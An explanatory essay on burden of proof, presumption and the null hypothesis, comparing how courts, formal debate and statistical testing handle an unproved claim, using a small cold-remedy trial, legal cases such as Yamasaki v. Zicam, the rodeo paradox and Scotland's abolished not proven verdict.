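# Burden of proof and the null hypothesis: how courts, debates and science treat an unproved claim

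## Burden of proof, standard of proof, presumption and null hypothesis

In law and formal debate, the burden of proof is one party's obligation to support a claim, and that party loses if the support falls short. In statistics, the null hypothesis is the hypothesis that a test uses to calculate what data to expect, and that the test may reject. People who argue about contested claims often treat the two as one idea, that anyone who asserts that something exists or works must prove it, and that until then the answer is no.

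Suppose the only evidence on whether a new remedy shortens colds is one small trial. The researchers sort twenty patients into ten pairs with similar colds, give one patient in each pair the remedy and the other a placebo, and note who recovers first. The patient on the remedy recovers first in eight of the ten pairs. That is encouraging, but few people would call it proof.

The same inconclusive clinical trial can help a remedy's seller in court, hurt the remedy's supporters in a debate and leave the question open in science. If a disappointed buyer sues the seller for false advertising, the buyer has to show that the advertisement is false. The clinical trial does not show that, so the buyer loses and the seller goes on selling. In a debate, one side supports the motion that the remedy shortens colds, and in many formats the judge gives the round to the opponents if the supporters fail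 to make their case. The researchers who ran the clinical trial do not declare a winner. They report that the result was not statistically significant, and they may apply for money to run a larger trial.

The lawsuit resembles a real one. Venus Yamasaki bought a Zicam nasal spray in a California drugstore in about 2019, relying on the words "clinically proven to shorten colds", and later sued. In *Yamasaki v. Zicam LLC et al* (2021), a federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed her complaint but gave her time to amend it. Her main allegation was that the seller lacked adequate evidence, and California law does not let a private buyer sue on that ground. She needed evidence that directly conflicted with the seller's claim. She cited studies in which zinc remedies failed to shorten colds, but the spray contained no zinc. The judge made no finding on whether the spray works.

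"Clinically proven" is a statement about proof, so if no proof exists, the words look false even if the spray works. In a case about a slimming product, the Ninth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, said it was unsettled under California law whether a buyer can challenge such words without evidence against the underlying claim.

### Who, how much, and what if not

The term "burden of proof" combines three questions: who must bring evidence, how much is enough, and what happens if it is not enough. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by the legal theorists Prakken and Sartor, answers all three by defining the main legal burden as a requirement that one party prove a statement to a specified degree or lose the issue. This definition is convenient for a court, which needs all three answers before it can give judgment. Elsewhere it is more useful to take the questions separately.

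The burden of proof concerns who must bring evidence, and lawyers divide it in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on an issue for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing the issue if the judge or jury remains unpersuaded at the end. A buyer with no evidence fails the burden of production, and the judge can decide the issue without weighing anything. A buyer who brings two good studies against two equally good ones from the seller has met the burden of production, but still loses if the buyer also bears the burden of persuasion and the jury cannot decide.

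Who carries the burden depends on the proceeding as well as on the claim. The California rule that defeated Yamasaki goes back to *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, an appeal that Grignon (2003) decided. A campaigning group had sued a seller of homeopathic remedies over its claims for 50 products. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2017), an advocacy group, the plaintiff offered no evidence and argued that the seller should have to prove that the products worked, but the court refused. California does allow public prosecutors to demand that an advertiser substantiate a claim, as the Northern District of California noted. To protect advertisers from harassment, it denies private plaintiffs the same power. The seller of an untested remedy may therefore have to produce its evidence for a prosecutor but not for a customer.

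The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be to meet the burden. Ordinary civil cases require that a claim be more probable than not, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Meeting the burden of production takes far less than either. People also set standards outside the courts, mostly without stating them. Eight recoveries out of ten might be enough evidence for someone with a sore throat to buy a cheap remedy, but far from enough for a health service deciding whether to buy it for a whole country.

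The presumption determines what happens if the evidence falls short. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) quotes a definition in the tradition of the rhetorician Richard Whately, by which a presumption "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The article interprets this view as giving a claim a special kind of warrant that makes it acceptable. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes the presumptions of courts more modestly, as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone meets an evidentiary burden. A presumption that gives warrant offers some reason to accept what is presumed, whereas a judge can follow a practical instruction without having an opinion on whether the presumed claim is true.

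The answers can also vary independently. A legislature could leave the burden on the buyer and raise the standard, or it could leave both alone and change the consequence, so that an undecided case waited for a better trial instead of ending in judgment for the seller. Similarly, someone who says "the burden of proof is on you" in an everyday argument is saying who should bring evidence, but not how much evidence would be enough. A listener who accepts the burden has not agreed that the claim is false if the evidence falls short.

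### The null hypothesis and the two errors

In the cold trial, the null hypothesis is that the remedy makes no difference, so either patient in a pair is equally likely to recover first. A null hypothesis usually states "no difference", but it can state something else. The alternative hypothesis is the hypothesis, or range of hypotheses, set against the null. Here it is that the remedy helps, which covers everything from the treated patient recovering first in slightly more than half the pairs to the treated patient recovering first in all of them.

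The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the remedy does nothing, luck alone will put the treated patient ahead in eight or more pairs out of ten about 5.5% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.055. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold they set in advance, called the significance level, which is usually 0.05. Eight pairs is just short of what is needed to reject it at that level, while nine would have been enough, with a p-value of about 0.01.

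*Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* (Banerjee, Chitnis and colleagues, 2009), an introduction for medical researchers, leaves out the words "at least as extreme" and refers to the probability of getting the study's results by chance. But in a large trial every exact result is improbable, whether or not the remedy works, so we can infer little from that improbability alone.

A test that ends in rejecting or not rejecting the null hypothesis can go wrong in two ways.

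| | The remedy makes no difference (null true) | The remedy helps (null false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Test rejects the null** | Type I error | No error |
| **Test does not reject the null** | No error | Type II error |

A type I error means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, such as by concluding that a useless cold remedy works. A type II error means failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, such as by missing a remedy that works. Researchers can decide beforehand how much risk of each error to accept. Many studies accept a 5% chance of a type I error if the null hypothesis is true and a 20% chance of a type II error if an effect of a stated size exists. Banerjee and colleagues call these figures somewhat arbitrary.

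The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. A type II risk of 20% means a power of 80%. If the remedy in the cold trial puts the treated patient ahead in seven pairs out of ten on average, a trial of ten pairs would produce the nine or more needed to reject the null hypothesis only about 15% of the time. Its power would therefore be about 15%, and it would miss a useful remedy 85% of the time. A result of "not significant" from such a trial is very weak evidence that the remedy is useless.

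Probability has so far meant how often something would happen in repeated trials. It can also express how confident a person is. *Belief*, an encyclopedia entry by Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), describes a scale for this confidence, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. The order matters, since most people with measles have a rash but most people with a rash do not have measles. A prior probability is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. Someone who has watched twenty cold remedies fail might give the twenty-first a prior probability of 0.05 of working.

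The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data. A p-value of 0.055 therefore does not mean that the remedy being tested has a 94.5% chance of working. Two people who gave the remedy a 5% and a 50% chance of working before reading the same trial should not end up equally confident afterward.

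### Believing, suspending judgment and acting as if

Someone who hears about the eight pairs can believe that the remedy works, believe that it does not, or suspend judgment. In *Suspended Judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013) argues that to suspend judgment is to take a stand of a sort, that of being undecided, and not just to lack a belief. She points out that people in the Stone Age had no belief about what the Large Hadron Collider would find, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Even thinking about a question is not enough, since a person may start to consider it, be interrupted, and forget it.

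Someone who says "I don't believe that it works" may never have thought about the remedy, may have looked at the trial and remained undecided, or may think the remedy is useless. In conversation, people easily confuse the last two, and many quarrels about who must prove what begin with that confusion.

A person can suspend judgment and still favour one side, as Friedman allows. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath describes a patient with new spots on the skin. Similar spots have always turned out to be harmless, which suggests that these are too, but the patient has good reason to wait for a definitive test due in a few days. McGrath would keep "suspending judgment" for this kind of postponement and use "agnosticism" for the neutral attitude. Most epistemologists use the terms interchangeably, and the distinction matters little for the cold remedy. It matters more that someone can put the probability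 that the remedy works at 0.7 and still decline to say that it works. Philosophers disagree about how high a degree of belief must be to count as plain belief, and whether the two are even the same kind of state.

A person can act as if a claim were true without believing it, although belief typically disposes people to act that way, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini note. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor pretence. For example, a person with a cold may take the remedy because it is cheap and harmless, while thinking that it probably does nothing. A hospital pharmacist with the same opinion may leave it off the hospital's list.

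People often have to act before they have formed an opinion. A statistics textbook from Macmillan gives the example of a truckload of potatoes for making potato chips. The buyer inspects a sample and must then accept or reject the load, even if he suspends judgment about the potatoes. The statistician Jerzy Neyman defined the language of testing for this sort of situation. In a passage that Etz (2014) quotes, Neyman wrote that to accept a hypothesis "means only to take action A rather than action B", and does not imply believing it.

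Courts act similarly. As Prakken and Sartor stress, a judge or jury can find a burden of persuasion unmet because they are unconvinced that the claim is true, without believing that it is false. The judge who rules for the seller of the cold remedy may privately think that it doesn't work.

Statistics textbooks are less consistent on this point. Among those that Etz collects, one says that a nonsignificant result leaves the null hypothesis merely tenable, another that it leads to provisional acceptance, and a third that the researcher either rejects or accepts the hypothesis. In a single article, Banerjee and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant result does not imply that there is no association, but also conclude that researchers "accept by default" a null hypothesis they fail to reject. These two statements are compatible if "accept" means to act for the time being as if the null hypothesis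 were true, but contradictory if it means to believe the hypothesis.

A table in the same article compares the researcher to a judge, which is how many students first meet the null hypothesis. The judge starts by presuming that the defendant is innocent, and the researcher by presuming that there is no association, in the article's example between the influenza drug Tamiflu and psychotic symptoms. Guilt corresponds to the alternative hypothesis, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to the significance level. Convicting an innocent person is the type I error, and acquitting a criminal is the type II error. The comparison leads easily to the popular argument that science, like a criminal court, presumes that a thing does not exist or does not work, and that whoever says otherwise carries the burden of proof. Whether that argument follows depends on how courts handle doubt and on the role the null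 hypothesis plays in a test.

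## How courts decide who loses when doubt remains

Courts need a rule for doubtful cases because, as the philosopher Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, a court cannot end its work with a "maybe". The accused goes to prison or goes home, and a child at risk stays with the family or leaves it. Refusing to decide would not help, because if a judge did not decide whether the seller of the cold remedy owed the buyer a refund, the seller would keep the money, as if the seller had won.

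American criminal courts come closest to leaving a case undecided. If the jurors cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecutor may try the case again with a new jury. But if the jurors all agree that the evidence is inconclusive, they have to acquit.

The rules described here are those of Anglo-American law. The world's legal systems share no single approach to proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*. Wright's *Proving Facts* says that lawyers who know both traditions commonly assume that, even in ordinary civil cases, the standard of proof in common-law countries differs radically from that in civil-law countries such as France and Germany.

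### The three burdens in a trial

Suppose the buyer's claim that the advertisement is false goes to trial before a jury. She presents her evidence first, and the seller may then ask the judge to end the case. The judge considers whether a reasonable jury could find for her on that evidence. If not, she has not met the burden of production, and she loses without the jury deliberating.

If the buyer presents a respectable study in which the remedy did nothing, the case continues. No rule obliges the seller to answer, but a seller who stays silent may well lose, because the jury has heard only one side. Lawyers call this pressure to answer the tactical burden. It is an estimate of "who is winning at a particular point in time", a phrase that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes from the legal scholar Williams. When the seller presents the ten-pair clinical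 trial, the burden passes back to the buyer, and it can change sides many times in an afternoon.

The burden of production can also shift, but only when a legal rule shifts it. *The jury and the risk of nonpersuasion* gives the example of a posted letter. If jurors believe the letter was properly addressed and posted, they must find that it arrived unless there is evidence that it did not. The party who denies receiving it therefore has to produce that evidence.

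The burden of persuasion stays with the same party throughout the trial, even if the evidence starts to favour the other side. The law assigns this burden issue by issue and does not always give it to the party who started the case. It can also give the burden of production to one party and the burden of persuasion to the other. *§ 4.05 Key Points* explains that in some American jurisdictions, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defence. The defendant usually knows best what happened, and without such a rule prosecutors would have to disprove every conceivable defence. Federal law puts both burdens on a defendant who pleads insanity.

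When people in everyday arguments say the burden of proof has shifted, they usually mean the tactical burden. They are saying that they have made a good point and want the other side to answer it.

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called the burden of persuasion the "risk of nonpersuasion" and explained it with an example from outside the courts. A man wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival wants the investor to keep out. The investor will pay only if he learns that the property is profitable. If he remains in doubt, he keeps his money, and the rival wins without making an argument. Wigmore added that the rival still takes a risk by saying nothing, since he cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough to persuade the investor.

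Wigmore thought that all attempts at persuasion have this structure, and that the law differs mainly in specifying which propositions each side must establish. When the investor is in doubt, the rival benefits because of what the investor happens to want. But in court, legislators and judges choose who benefits from doubt, and they can choose differently for self-defence and for insanity.

### How much proof is enough

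Anglo-American courts mainly use three standards of proof. The ordinary civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Courts apply it by judging how convincing the evidence is, so one good witness can outweigh five poor ones. Some serious civil decisions, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will, require clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter standard. Criminal convictions require the strictest, proof beyond reasonable doubt. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and the victims' families later won a civil suit over the same deaths. The two verdicts are consistent because evidence can make guilt more likely than not and still leave a reasonable doubt.

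Judges have been reluctant to define reasonable doubt. One American appeals court held that jurors already know what it is, and that definitions only "muddy the water". Legal probabilists, who analyse trials with probability theory, have been more willing to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes theirs as a minority view among legal scholars and gives typical thresholds: a probability above 0.5 for preponderance, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and perhaps 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to the American judge Richard Posner, judges who have to put a number on reasonable doubt generally choose a figure between 0.75 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.75, one in four defendants whose guilt was just probable enough for a conviction would be innocent, compared with one in twenty at 0.95.

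One way to choose a figure is to ask how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant is liable (or, in a criminal case, guilty). Let C1 be the cost of a wrong finding against the defendant, and C2 the cost of a wrong finding in the defendant's favour. A finding against the defendant is a mistake only if the defendant is not liable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. A finding for the defendant is a mistake only if the defendant is liable, so its expected cost is p × C2. The court should find against the defendant when that has the lower expected cost:

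(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and therefore

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

In an ordinary civil case, wrongly taking a thousand dollars from the seller is about as bad as wrongly denying a thousand dollars to the buyer. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which matches the preponderance standard. The traditional guide for criminal cases is the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

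The threshold for conviction depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful conviction and the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Both errors are worse in a murder case than in a shoplifting case, but if both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. Scholars disagree about whether more serious charges call for stronger proof, and the philosopher Larry Laudan has questioned whether convicting the innocent is as much worse than acquitting the guilty as the tradition assumes.

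Blackstone's remark is about numbers of people, however, and a threshold of 10/11 does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio depends on which cases come to trial as well as on the standard. Suppose a court using this threshold tries 1,000 defendants, each with a 0.95 probability of guilt. It convicts them all, about 50 of them wrongly. If each had a 0.90 probability of guilt, the court would acquit them all, including about 900 who were guilty.

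The mix of cases also matters to a common defence of the civil standard, that a threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest mistakes overall. The Stanford entry reports a proof that this holds however the probabilities are distributed across cases. *Standards and Methods of Proof* (2025) objects that the result depends on who goes to trial. If defendants dislike risk more than plaintiffs do, for example, many defendants who deserve to win will settle, so those who go to trial will more often be in the wrong. Both points can be right, because the proof assumes that jurors' probabilities are accurate for the cases they hear, and jurors who know nothing about settlements may get them wrong.

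The formula also shows that the effect of moving the burden of persuasion depends on the standard of proof. In a civil case, moving it from the buyer to the seller changes the result only if the jury thinks the two sides are exactly equally probable. But if criminal defendants had to prove their innocence to the standard prosecutors must now meet to prove guilt, courts would convict everyone whose probability of guilt was between about 0.09 and 0.91, all of whom they should now acquit.

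A threshold of this kind is a rule for choosing a verdict. A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.8 should vote to acquit, although she thinks the defendant probably did it. On the same evidence, a civil jury should find for the plaintiff, and the two juries can agree completely about what happened. Doubling the harm of a wrongful conviction in the formula raises the threshold without making the defendant any less likely to be guilty. The formula also does not determine whether a juror at 0.8 believes the defendant is guilty or suspends judgment.

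### The spectator who may not have paid

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a case that challenges the use of probability thresholds. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. On this evidence the probability that he did not pay is 0.501, just above the civil threshold, yet most people feel that the organisers should lose. The organisers could bring the same case against every other spectator, and if they won every time, they would collect again from the 499 who had paid.

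The court would make 499 mistakes if it found against all 1,000 spectators and 501 if it found for all of them, so counting mistakes does not explain the feeling. Only a few writers have therefore accepted that the organisers should win. They argue that eyewitnesses are often wrong too, and that preferring their word to good statistics is a bias that makes trials less accurate. Courts do sometimes accept evidence that is almost entirely statistical. Some American appeals courts have ruled that a DNA match from a database search can support a conviction without any other evidence. But the chance of a coincidental match in such cases may be one in many millions, while nearly half of the rodeo crowd had paid.

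Other replies keep the threshold and look for something missing from the organisers' case. The legal scholar Dale Nance distinguishes the amount of evidence from its balance. A jury that has heard one hesitant witness and a jury that has heard forty witnesses may both put the probability at 0.6, but the first has much less to go on. Nance argues that a plaintiff should not win unless the evidence is reasonably complete, meaning it includes what a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. His argument works well for a similar puzzle, in which a bus knocks down a colour-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. If she sues that company on the percentage alone, the court can ask why she did not look for timetables or drivers' records.

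It is less clear that this reply works for the rodeo, where by stipulation there is no other evidence to find. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, the evidence is missing because of how the scenario is set up, and nobody is at fault. One might answer that the organisers could have issued tickets, so the lack of evidence is their own fault. Even so, the distinction is useful well beyond this puzzle, because a probability does not show how much evidence it is based on.

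Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject probability thresholds. Under their account, called relative plausibility, jurors compare the parties' explanations, and the side whose explanation best fits the evidence should win. The head count at the rodeo is equally consistent with this spectator's story that he paid at the gate and the organisers' story that he slipped in. In line with this account, psychologists have found that jurors tend to put the evidence together into stories and choose the best one.

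But the better of two stories can be improbable. If the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.3, the defendant's has 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 belongs to possibilities neither side raised, the plaintiff would win with a story that is probably false. A criminal court would also need a stricter version of the test, since a prosecutor whose story is only somewhat better than the defendant's has not removed reasonable doubt.

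Edward Cheng also proposes that jurors compare stories, but using probabilities. His proposal addresses a second difficulty that Cohen raised. Suppose the buyer of the cold remedy has to prove that the advertisement was false and that she relied on it, and the jury gives each claim a probability of 0.7. She has proved each claim to the civil standard. But if the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so she would lose if her case as a whole had to exceed 0.5.

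Cheng would compare the buyer's story with each alternative separately. The probability is 0.21 that the advertisement was false but she did not rely on it, 0.21 that she relied on a true advertisement, and 0.09 that she is wrong on both points. Her story has a probability of 0.49, the highest of the four, so she wins. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the seller could say that at least one of her claims is false, which has a probability of 0.51. The verdict then depends on how finely the court divides the seller's side of the case, and Cheng needs a reason to divide it one way rather than another.

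For the rodeo, Cheng argues that the head count has no value as evidence against this particular spectator, because the organisers could have presented the same figures whether or not he had paid. Christian Dahlman replies that, on plausible assumptions, the figures are more likely if the spectator did not pay. He argues that the organisers should lose for a different reason. If courts held spectators liable on the head count alone, people would gain nothing by paying at the gate. This seems the most convincing of the replies, because it explains the intuition without denying that the probability is 0.501. The threshold formula includes only the harm from a mistake in the case at hand and omits the verdict's effect on how people behave afterward.

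### Is the presumption of innocence a low prior probability?

A juror who reasons with probabilities needs a starting probability of guilt, and the presumption of innocence seems to require a low one. In *State v. Skipper*, the Supreme Court of Connecticut considered what would happen if it were zero. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a prior probability in light of evidence, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so every defendant would be acquitted. The court concluded that the theorem is incompatible with the presumption. In *On Rational Jurisprudence*, Dale (2022) replies that presuming innocence does not mean ruling out guilt, since a trial makes sense only if both are possible when it begins.

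Posner proposed that jurors start at 50%, so that neither side has an advantage. But the starting point can decide a case. Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of people who did not leave the blood would match it by chance. If the prior probability that the defendant left the blood is 1%, then out of 10,000 such defendants, 100 left it and match, while 495 of the other 9,900 match by coincidence. A match therefore raises the probability only to 100 out of 595, or about 17%. If the prior is 50%, then 5,000 defendants left the blood and match, and 250 match by coincidence, so the probability rises to about 95%. Starting at 50% favors the prosecution when thousands of people could have left the blood, because a match on a fairly common blood type would be enough to pass the threshold of 0.91.

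Dale also proved a theorem that suggests the prior probability of guilt matters less than either Posner or the Connecticut court supposed. It shows that, under certain assumptions, any juror's pattern of verdicts matches that of some "Bayesian threshold juror", who starts with a prior probability of guilt, revises it by Bayes' theorem and convicts if the result reaches a fixed threshold. The theorem assumes that the juror being matched would acquit after hearing no testimony and convict after hearing some possible collection of testimony. It also assumes that any testimony is logically consistent with both guilt and innocence, since witnesses can lie or make mistakes.

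A juror's prior includes opinions about both guilt and how guilt relates to every possible collection of testimony. Because the testimony never logically settles the matter, one can choose those opinions so that the probability of guilt is high after each collection on which the juror would convict and low after each of the others. The model therefore allows even jurors nobody would want, such as Dale's example of one who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, whatever they say. Posner's 50% starting probability of guilt does not help much, since Dale shows that a juror can start there and still convict on hearing any testimony at all.

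A juror can honour or violate the presumption of innocence whether they start with a low or a middling prior probability of guilt. The presumption clearly requires an acquittal if the prosecution presents nothing. It also limits what jurors may consider. Outside court, one might reasonably think someone is more likely to be guilty because prosecutors have charged them, but jurors must set that thought aside and base their verdict on the evidence developed at the trial. These requirements fit Crummey's description of legal presumptions as practical instructions better than the idea that the presumption reports anyone's opinion about the defendant.

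### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

For nearly three centuries, Scottish juries could choose among three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. The third was a second form of acquittal, although it may look like a way for a court to leave a question open. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Beyond Doubt*, describe it as a historical accident. In the seventeenth century, Scottish juries began to report only whether particular facts were proven, and the judge then decided guilt. A jury in 1728 re-established the right to find a defendant not guilty, but "not proven" remained available.

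"Not guilty" and "not proven" had the same legal effect. Judges told jurors so, and the appeal court discouraged judges from trying to explain any difference. Many people took "not proven" to mean that the jury thought the accused was guilty but that the evidence fell short. Juries used it for about 30% of their acquittals between 2015 and 2020. It let them express doubt about the accused's innocence, but the prosecution still lost and the accused went free.

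Supporters said that the verdict could reassure the complainer in a sexual offence case that the jury had not disbelieved her. They also said that it protected innocent people by giving an acceptable alternative to jurors who might otherwise convict on slightly too little evidence. Critics had objected to it since 1846, when the judge Lord Cockburn argued that it stigmatised people who had not been proved guilty, and so conflicted with the presumption of innocence.

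To test some of these claims, Chalmers and colleagues helped to run an experiment with 863 members of the public in 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a film of a rape or assault trial, lasting about an hour, and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries had three verdicts available and half had two. Scottish Legal News' *Not proven* reports that jurors appeared less willing to convict when "not proven" was available. Since the standard of proof was the same for everyone, a second name for acquittal should have made no difference. Either some jurors with three verdicts acquitted without a reasonable doubt, or some jurors with two convicted despite having one. The experiment cannot show which, so it does not establish that the "not proven" verdict protected the innocent.

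Scotland has now abolished the "not proven" verdict. Under the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, the only verdicts are guilty and not guilty, in trials with or without a jury. The new rule for juries came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the official text of *Part 6 Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025). The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the old rules continue only for jury trials in which the court had read the indictment to the jury before that date, and for trials without a jury in which the first witness had been sworn in before then.

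The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) explains that Scotland abolished the verdict because many people misunderstood it, no statute defined it, and it could leave complainers without closure and the accused with a lingering stigma. The same reform raised the threshold for conviction from a simple majority of the 15 jurors to at least 10. If only nine favour a guilty verdict, the jury "must return a verdict of not guilty", so even a divided jury reaches a final verdict.

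An acquittal in Scotland now covers both defendants the jurors think are innocent and those they think are probably guilty. Some other legal systems have distinguished between the two. Italy used to have a separate acquittal for lack of evidence. In California, someone acquitted by a jury can petition for a declaration of "factual innocence", which carries a right to compensation.

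## How formal debate assigns presumption and the burden of proof

Debating leagues, like courts, need a rule for contests that nobody clearly wins. The usual starting point is *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook by the Anglican clergyman Richard Whately, first published in 1828. Whately revised it sixteen times, according to *The Play Of Presumption* (2002). In the 1836 edition, he advises speakers to work out at the start which side has the presumption and to make sure the audience knows it.

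Whately described a presumption in favour of a claim as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim is already in place and anyone who disputes it has to give a reason. He insisted that this does not make the claim probable. Presuming a prisoner innocent means only that the accusers must prove the charge. It does not mean that most people who come to trial are innocent, or that the court takes the prisoner's innocence for granted, since it would then have to release him at once.

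Richard Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be able to hold it against any attack but lose if they march out to fight in the open. Someone who faces an unsupported accusation makes this mistake if he tries to prove his innocence instead of challenging his accuser to prove the charge. His evidence will often be inconclusive and may even raise suspicion, because he has let his listeners forget that the accuser has offered no evidence.

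Whately gave the presumption to every existing institution. He was willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, but whoever wants a change should show that something better is possible, because change is not good in itself. One presumption can also defeat another. For example, someone who wants to lift a restriction can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so those who defend the restriction must show that it is necessary.

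He applied the same reasoning to religion. The first Christians had to give people reasons to believe them, but once Christianity was established, those who denied its divine origin had to suggest how else it could have arisen. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each has a presumption in favour of the church he already belongs to. This can help each of them decide when to change churches, but an onlooker cannot use it to judge which church is right.

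Whately did not always keep presumption and probability apart. Because the Church had had bishops for many centuries, he thought one might fairly assume that bishops dated from the beginning of Christianity until someone identified a later origin. That is a conclusion about history, and already holding the established position is not evidence for it. He also saw a disadvantage in having the presumption. People brought up as Christians may not ask why they should believe until they meet an objection, whereas converts have to ask at the start.

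### The rules of a debating round

In policy debate, which is common in American schools, the affirmative team proposes a change and the negative team opposes it. Christian Communicators of America's *Policy Debate FAQ* (2018), a judging guide for one league, requires the affirmative to win four "stock issues". It must show that its plan falls within the motion, that the problem is significant, that the problem will persist without the plan, and that the plan would solve or greatly reduce it. The guide compares these issues to the legs of a stool, because the negative needs to defeat only one to win. If the issues were independent and the affirmative had an 80% chance of winning each, it would have about a 41% chance of winning the round.

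The affirmative must present a complete case in its first speech. If neither team convinces the judge, the negative wins, because the league assumes that change is bad. Whately made the weaker claim that change is not good in itself.

Both teams also have a "burden of rejoinder", a duty to answer the other side's arguments. If a team does not answer an argument in its next speech, the judge awards the argument to the team that made it, even if the judge knows it is wrong. Other organisers have similar rules. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) quotes a guideline from Auckland: "An argument, however weak, stands until it is rebutted".

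Suppose the motion is that the health service should supply the cold remedy free of charge. The first affirmative speaker argues that the country loses millions of working days to colds, that the health service's rules exclude cold remedies, and that pharmacies could dispense this one. Her evidence that it works is the clinical trial in which the treated patient recovered first in eight of ten pairs.

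The negative replies that the trial is worthless because the untreated patients did not receive a placebo. The judge has read the trial and knows this is false. But the next affirmative speaker talks about working days and never mentions the placebo, so the judge must treat the trial as worthless. Since the affirmative has no other evidence that the remedy works, it loses the issue of whether its plan would solve the problem, and therefore loses the round. The judge can point out the negative's error on the ballot but cannot use it to change the result.

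The affirmative could have put the placebo back in dispute with a single sentence. Unlike the presumption, which favours only the negative, the rule on unanswered arguments favours whichever team is more alert. If the affirmative had claimed that the treated patient recovered first in all ten pairs, and the negative had not answered, the judge would have had to accept that figure.

In court, a jury can find the buyer's evidence unconvincing even if the seller never answers it, but in this league a team concedes any argument it doesn't answer. The league's main reason is that teams could otherwise drop an argument in one speech and revive it in the next, so their opponents wouldn't know which arguments they had to answer. The league also regards debate as training in argument. If judges voted for the best policy, the affirmative would win every round once a team had found that policy.

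Some judges use other standards. NFHS's *Judging Policy Debate*, a presentation from the American federation of high school associations, lists stock issues as one of three standards a judge may use. The others are policymaking, in which the judge weighs the plan's benefits against its costs, and tabula rasa, in which the debaters argue about how the judge should decide. NCFCA, another league, lets judges use any reasonable method (NCFCA, 2025).

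Some coaches think judges have become too willing to reward unanswered arguments. In *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, the American coach Bryce Piotrowski imagines a team arguing, without evidence, that data centres use so much water that they will cause human extinction. The other team never answers this argument but is otherwise winning. Piotrowski thinks a judge who votes for the first team is rewarding poor argument in the name of neutrality. He would ignore any argument he could not explain back to the debaters without adding reasoning of his own.

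This resembles the burden of production in law, since a team would have to present a minimally adequate argument before its opponents had to answer. It would get rid of the extinction argument, but not the false claim about the placebo, which is clear and would be a good reason to doubt the trial if it were true.

### Global and local burdens

Throughout the cold-remedy round, the affirmative had the burden of showing that the health service should supply the remedy. When the negative attacked the trial, the affirmative took on a second burden, to answer that attack. If the affirmative had quoted the trial's description of the placebo, the negative would have had to reply or raise another objection.

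In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) calls a burden global if it applies to the whole discussion and local if it arises from a particular move. Ideally, the participants settle the global burden at the start. In a trial, the burden of persuasion on an issue resembles a global burden, and the tactical burden is local.

A person with only a local burden has to answer one point but does not have to prove the opposite conclusion. The negative team never has to prove that the remedy is useless.

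Local burdens are easy to miss. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why the government has targeted his constituents with "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister replies that the government is retraining employees and proceeding humanely. He lets the words "savage and unacceptable" stand, when he could have asked the questioner to justify them. Walton regards this as the mistake Whately warned about, leaving a fort that one could have defended.

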